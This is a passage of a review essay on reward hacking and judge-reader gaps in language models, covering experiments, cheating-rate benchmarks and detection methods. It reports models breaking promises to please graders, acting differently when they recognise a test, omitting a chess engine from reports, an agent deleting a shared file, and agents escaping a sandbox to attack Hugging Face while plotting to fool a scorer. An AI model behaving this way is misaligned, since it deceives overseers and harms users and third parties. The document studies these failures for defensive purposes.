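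Another experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. Some documents said that the grader rewarded finishing while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others said the reverse. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time after reading the first set of documents and 9% after the second. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the early one. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

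Training that taught models to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each followed the grader's preference between two ways of writing a list in Python. The average difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 in the unmodified model, and 15 points for the one based on Kimi K2.5, up from 2. The documents never mentioned test files, so learning to cheat on tests seems to have made both models more responsive to a grader's preferences.

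This matters for writing because quotation marks, like most features of prose, have no correct form. If a reward-seeking model predicts that judges will favor vivid metaphors, it may use them even when the user asked for plain language. One version of o3 did something similar with a much simpler request. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also included data showing that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model followed the grader.

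A reward-seeking model would stop printing headers once it believed that graders disliked them, while a model that had merely learned to print headers would presumably keep printing them regardless. Researchers could test for this difference with documents in which graders and readers disagree about headers or metaphors.

Højmark and colleagues mostly used short programming tasks, but they found the same pattern of dishonesty in a task about falsifying regulatory reports. They expect reward-seeking to vary with the setting. A model might think about graders in tasks that resemble its training, but rely on what usually satisfies users in ordinary chat. The trend over time comes from a single training run. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a null result on a new model could mean the method had failed.

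### How often current models cheat

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic do much better in tests that the security company Gray Swan published on 1 December. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that in one scenario, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

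| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Twenty-five scenarios are too few for a precise ranking. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but even 7.8% is far below the rates for the worst models. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

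TechRadar covered Gray Swan's results on 6 December under the summary "The end of reward hacking?" (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). The results may overstate the progress, because a model that recognises a test without being told could get a better score than its everyday behaviour deserves. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt models into a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, lowering the rate from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

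Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 also found signs of test awareness. In 43% of transcripts, a judge model concluded that Claude had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed Claude's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to adjust the model's safety results.

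peralice also found a problem with what Fable 5.2 wrote about its work. In some attempts that a grader had marked as cheating, Fable's description made the solution look legitimate, and peralice at first blamed the grader. In fact, the description gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the difference was large enough to matter. Gray Swan's cheating rates cover what agents do in set tasks, so they are no guide to whether a model pads an essay or flatters a reader.

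### Whether reward hacking is well defined

Some apparent cheating may come from unclear instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a chess test by Dean Valentine in which GPT-6 Astra played against a strong program. The prompt said that the test measured "your ability" to play chess and that only a win would score. Astra used a chess engine available on the same computer in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and did not mention the engine in its final report.

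Hoang then linked the words to a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition didn't forbid the engine, but Astra stopped using it and lost all five games. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" worked nearly as well, and Astra used the engine in only one game out of ten. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, and that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one.

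There are good replies to the argument that the instructions were ambiguous. Models know the rules of chess. In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long pointed out that users need to know before asking that the AI will do what they mean. Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt to find the best wordings, which nobody can do for every request. The definition may have worked because it clarified the rule, or because it showed Astra what the evaluator was checking, much as peralice's added line did for Fable. Ambiguity is also a poor excuse for leaving the engine out of the report, since a player who thought it was allowed would have had no reason to hide it.

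Requests for writing are even less precise. Nobody who asks for a good story lists everything that would spoil it, so a model that pads the story to get a higher score from a judge hasn't broken a rule. This can still be reward hacking, which Wang, Tian and colleagues define as optimisation that raises the score but lowers the quality the developer wants. Researchers can check for it using only the scores and a separate measure of quality, without knowing what the model understood.

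The harder problem for prose is deciding whose opinion of quality counts. The choice doesn't always matter, since no reader wants a two-word summary of several news articles. But trained and untrained readers can disagree about fiction, so researchers should choose the readers and the questions before seeing any results. They can then make a testable claim, such as that the judge's scores rose while these readers' ratings fell. Without such a measure, calling a style reward hacking may only mean that the critic dislikes it. Heilig's criticism of GPT-5 is still partly open to this objection, because the reader experiments on AI fiction did not cover the kind of imagery he found.

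### From gaming graders to losing control

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He connects this risk to his concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

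Højmark and colleagues describe how this could lead to a loss of control. A model that behaves well only to satisfy a grader may stop behaving well when there is no grader or the grader can no longer affect it. In the extreme case, it might try to take over the process that assigns its reward. Safety tests might not detect this, because such a model would do well on them for the same reason it did well in training.

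An incident in July 2026 had some of these features. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents escaped from their offline test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's scoring program.

In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, the technology writer Glyn Moody (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, but doesn't dispute that the incidents happened. This objection applies more to claims about motive than to claims about danger, because an agent with no wish for power can still break into another company's systems while pursuing a test score.

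Other critics doubt that most everyday misbehaviour involves pursuing a reward, and think it looks more like habits left over from training. They cite Claude Fable's peculiar prose style, which tends to persist even after a user makes clear that they dislike it. A model trying to win the user's approval would change its style. Such habits can be harmful, but a takeover would require a model to adapt its plans as people tried to stop it.

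Examples of hacked prose mostly support the critics, because reinforcement alone can produce patterns such as the repeated pleas for help in Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. The o3 results are better evidence for Christiano's concern, because the model's honesty changed with its beliefs about what the grader would reward. The two accounts are compatible, since a model could write from habit in a chat and reason about its grader in a programming task.

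People often learn what an agent did from the agent's own report, so the report's prose also affects how easily they can catch more dangerous behaviour. Astra's reports left out the chess engine, and Fable's descriptions did not match its code. If a judge model rewards reports for sounding complete and successful, training could make such omissions more common.

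## Finding and reducing the gap between judges and readers

A developer who trains a model on a judge's scores needs to notice when those scores stop matching what readers think. Having people rate every text would cost too much, so researchers have looked for warning signs that a program can measure.

### Testing whether a score survives a change of format

If a text deserves its score, a change of format should make little difference. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, built a detector on this idea. Su's reformatting test changed only the format. The Evaluator Stress Test also changes the wording and compares the two effects:

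1. Make five versions of the text with the same content in a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. Keep the length within 5% of the original.
2. Make five more versions that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key information.
3. Check with language software that the new versions still mean the same as the original, and send doubtful cases to a person.
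4. Have the judge score every version. Δ_format is the original's score minus the average score of the reformatted versions, and Δ_content is the same for the reworded versions.
5. Calculate G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε), where ε is a small number that guards against division by zero. Flag the text if G is above 0.6.

Akter and colleagues give two example texts, which the judge scored 8.1 and 8.2 out of 10. People gave the first 7.9 and the second 5.1. Reformatting the first text lowered the judge's score by 0.08 and rewording it lowered the score by 0.15, so G is 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35, and the text passes. Reformatting the second text lowered the score by 0.31, but rewording it raised the score by 0.12, so G is 0.31/0.19, or about 1.6, and the test flags the text.

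That result is odd because Akter and colleagues say G lies between 0 and 1. The formula fails when rewording raises the score. If rewording had raised it by 0.35, G would have been negative and the text would have passed, even though the format mattered just as much. Δ_format is therefore worth checking separately as well.

The full detector also tracks whether the judge's scores still correlate with human ones and looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. On 1,200 examples labelled by people, Akter and colleagues report a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged texts that really were gamed) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of gamed texts that the detector flagged). But they give the same figures for the best of eight combinations of task and judge, so these can't be the average across all eight. Elsewhere they report a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 75.2%, which fit the eight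 results better. About 17% of the examples were gamed. At that rate, and with the lower figures, the detector would flag about 179 of every 1,000 texts, including 50 by mistake, and miss 42 gamed ones.

The format test alone caught 76% of the gaming that depended on format. It caught only 18% of fabricated citations, 14% of confident false claims and 12% of sycophantic answers, because a false claim is just as convincing in a paragraph as in a list. The invented policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment would probably pass for the same reason. The correlation check caught about 70% of these cases, but it needs human scores, so the detector still depends on people to catch the texts most likely to mislead readers.

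### Second judges and blind panels

A second judge is cheaper than a group of people, but it helps only where it makes different mistakes from the first. Gehrmann had several models decide whether news articles supported their summaries. The models matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time. If two such judges made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on about 60% of the summaries. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89%, so when one was wrong, the other was usually wrong too. Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the labels, since human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

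Human reviewers who don't know each text's source can separate qualities that an automated judge might confuse. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts reviewed research proposals by AI models alongside papers that human researchers went on to publish. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A judge that took good presentation as a sign of a good idea would have overrated them.

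Panels have limits too, because a small one can't tell which of two texts is better when they are close. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared each of 60 proposals from a trained model with one derived from a published paper. All three gave the same verdict on only 5% to 12% of the pairs, depending on the question. Three people choosing at random between "better", "worse" and "tied" would all agree 11% of the time. A judge that disagrees with the panel on such pairs isn't necessarily wrong.

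### Judging research proposals

Nobody can be sure which of two research proposals is better until someone has done the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict experts' opinions of such proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Each proposal went to four of ten experienced researchers, who scored it from 1 to 5, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. For every five questions, each researcher spent 90 minutes working alone and an hour in discussion, which came to about 90 hours of expert time in total.

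Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion didn't raise the overall figure, but agreement reached 68% on the judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about afterwards. Based on the transcripts, Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of disagreements to different expectations about what would work, 21% to different priorities, and 17% to misreadings of the proposal, which discussion can fix.

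The benchmark uses only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. After a limit on how often each proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with the researcher about which proposal is better 77% of the time, though the two scores behind each comparison may come from different people, which adds some noise. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

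The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were indistinguishable from chance. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general benchmarks, so being good at other tasks doesn't guarantee this kind of judgment. A model may also be better at satisfying other models than at satisfying people. One commentator's impression supports this, though it isn't a measurement. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, and says that most feedback on it has been negative.

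Some of the models' mistakes came from focusing on how well a proposal answered the original question, which the instructions told them not to do. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' estimates by up to 25 points.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the experts and the models both judged the proposals under limits that were too tight. The experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. The 60% and 77% figures therefore come from comparing fairly quick opinions, and neither shows which proposals would have led to good research.

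Stricter instructions can make a judge reject more work without making it much better at telling good work from bad. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified every proposal that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it identified 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones.

Models also have trouble choosing between their own ideas. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents each proposed five small experiments and picked one. The paper found no evidence that the experiments they picked were better than the ones they listed first.

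### Correcting reward models for length and style

One way to prevent reward hacking is to remove a known bias from the evaluator. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, do this without retraining the reward model. A reward model first converts a text into a list of numbers, h, and then calculates the score from h. The researchers average h over long correct answers to maths problems and over short correct answers to the same problems. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that mostly represents length. They then replace h with

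h − (p·h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. In two dimensions, if p is (1, 0), a text at (3, 4) moves to (0, 4), and the first number can no longer affect its score.

All five reward models tested had a length bias. An older one favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had trained them not to, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The correction reduced both biases without making the models less accurate on answers of ordinary length. It also reduced a bias against expressions of uncertainty. Without the correction, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with such an expression.

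The method failed on sycophancy and on preferences for particular models' writing styles, which don't correspond to a single direction. In another test, the correction increased one model's length bias. The main tests used questions with known answers, so they don't show whether readers would prefer the text a corrected reward model selects.

Even a successful correction for one bias can lead a policy to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this effect in general terms. For example, a policy that no longer gains from writing more may learn to sound more confident. The paper also cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two corrections for length made reward models agree less with people overall. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges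 that people often like detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

A developer should therefore test a correction on pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and on pairs in which they preferred the longer one. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes 1,000 pairs of the first kind, in which the longer answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the shorter one and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on these pairs, so the developer would also need the second kind.

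### Retrained judges, ensembles and rubrics

Developers can also train a judge on the texts that fooled it, labelled as bad. This works well against known tricks, and Zhao and colleagues used it to almost eliminate credit for near-empty answers. But a policy can then learn a trick that isn't in the new training data. Prover-verifier games address this by retraining the verifier in every round. In Akter and colleagues' experiments, hardened judges reduced gaming only from 19.2% to 12.4% of outputs.

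An ensemble combines several judges or reward models, so that a trick has to fool more than one of them to earn a high score. If three judges each accepted 20% of bad answers independently, all three would accept only 0.8% of them. Real judges, like those on Zhou's panel, share too many mistakes to reach that rate. Ensembles may be more useful for detecting gaming. Akter and colleagues found that disagreement between reward models identified gaming almost as well as their own detector, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.687 and 0.734 respectively.

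A rubric can help a judge too. On *TASTE*, most models did better with the experts' rubric than with no guidance. Adding examples of experts' choices helped only some models, and models often drew shallow lessons from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. But rubrics leave out many faults, and they didn't prevent overoptimisation when Liu and colleagues gave them to a non-reasoning judge.

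### Stopping earlier and rewarding understanding

If quality rises and then falls during training, the developer can keep the version from the peak. But the proxy score doesn't show where the peak is, and a gold-standard judge may not either, as happened with the fabricated refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Akter and colleagues used their detector to adjust training instead of ending it. With GPT-4 as judge, the correlation between its scores and people's had fallen from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten saved versions of the policy. The detector typically warned of a decline three versions before people noticed it. After a warning, the researchers lowered the scores of suspicious texts by 20%, switched judges at random or filtered the training data. The policy's win rate with human raters rose from 52.1% to 60.4%. This is one of the few remedies with a measured benefit to readers, but the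 experiments used Llama 3 models and judges that are now old.

Developers can also reward text that readers can follow and check. Prover-verifier games do this for maths solutions with some loss of accuracy, though the verifier is only a proxy for a human reader. Claude Opus 5.5's prose is less dense than Opus 5's, so commercial models can improve too, but the training method behind the change is unknown.

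The timing of feedback also matters. Collecting it after people know how things turned out, as in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, suits advice with a clear outcome but would be harder to apply to an essay or a story.

### What reward models and metrics could learn from each other

Many of these remedies have precedents in research on text-quality metrics. In the late 2010s, training models on word-overlap scores produced clumsy text, so researchers mixed in ordinary training or added other rewards. Later metrics that compared meaning instead of words reduced the problem considerably. By 2021, researchers had checked one such metric, BLEURT, against human ratings of translations before using it as a reward. Gehrmann points out that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's influential early model trained with human feedback, cites none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning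 for text and doesn't evaluate its reward model.

Gehrmann supports the claim of isolation with a citation analysis of up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between the fields. He also gives an example of what reward-model researchers could have missed. One reward-model benchmark includes difficult pairs of translations, and its creators had concluded that judging them required more sophisticated methods, though they hadn't tried any translation metric. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters.

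| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |

CometKiwi did best overall on translations out of English but was much worse on translations into English. This supports testing old metrics, but not replacing judges with them. On the news summaries, a dedicated metric also beat every model that Gehrmann prompted as a judge, but it had the advantage of being trained on similar data.

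Reward-model researchers could adopt the practice of defining one quality at a time and checking each against human ratings. Metrics researchers could learn from experiments like those of Gao and colleagues, which test whether a score stays accurate once a policy optimises for it. The fields can share only so much, because a metric used as a reward is no longer an independent test. Reward models also have to cover many tasks and follow a company's rules, such as those on what to refuse, so Gehrmann doubts that general benchmarks for them are very useful.

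### A protocol for testing readers

The experiments with human readers suggest how a developer could test a policy during training. The first step is to choose the readers before seeing any results. They should include the text's intended readers and specialists who can spot its errors. The developer should keep each group's results separate, because trained writers and ordinary readers can disagree about the same passages. Baig and colleagues recommend matching experts to their narrower areas of expertise.

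Readers should compare or assess texts from different saved versions of the policy without knowing which version produced them, and no reader should see two versions of the same text. A random sample shows what typical output is like. A second sample, drawn from the highest-scoring texts, is more likely to contain exploits, so its results should be kept separate from those of the random sample.

An overall rating is not enough, because people may like a text that misleads them. Three kinds of question cover more:

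| Quality | What to ask | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | A question that the text answers, or a request to explain a passage in the reader's own words | Correct answers and time taken |
| Accuracy | Whether the text is right, and how confident the reader is, for texts that researchers have already checked | How many wrong texts readers accept |
| Usefulness | To complete the task that the text is meant to help with, then rate the text | The result of the task, and the rating after the reader has seen that result |

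For fiction, readers could describe what happens in a scene or what an image means to them, and then say whether they want to read on. A detail would count as an error only if it contradicted the rest of the story.

The developer should test the original model first, then saved versions at regular intervals, before release, and whenever the judge's score jumps suddenly. Su's training run went wrong within a few hundred steps, so widely spaced tests could miss such a change. Between tests, someone on the team should read outputs, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the fabricated refusals.

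Such tests are affordable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in comprehension from 70% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 350 answers for each version. At five minutes per answer and the $25 an hour that Pan and colleagues paid, that costs about $730 per version, though specialists would cost more. Detecting a fall to 50% would take only about 90 answers per version. Several answers from one reader, or about one text, provide less information than the same number of independent answers, so a real test should be somewhat larger.

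Readers' answers should not become part of the reward, because the policy may then learn to satisfy the test. Each round of testing also needs new texts and questions. If readers' comprehension or accuracy falls while the judge's score rises, the developer can go back to the last version before the fall and compare its outputs with newer ones to find out what the judge has been rewarding.
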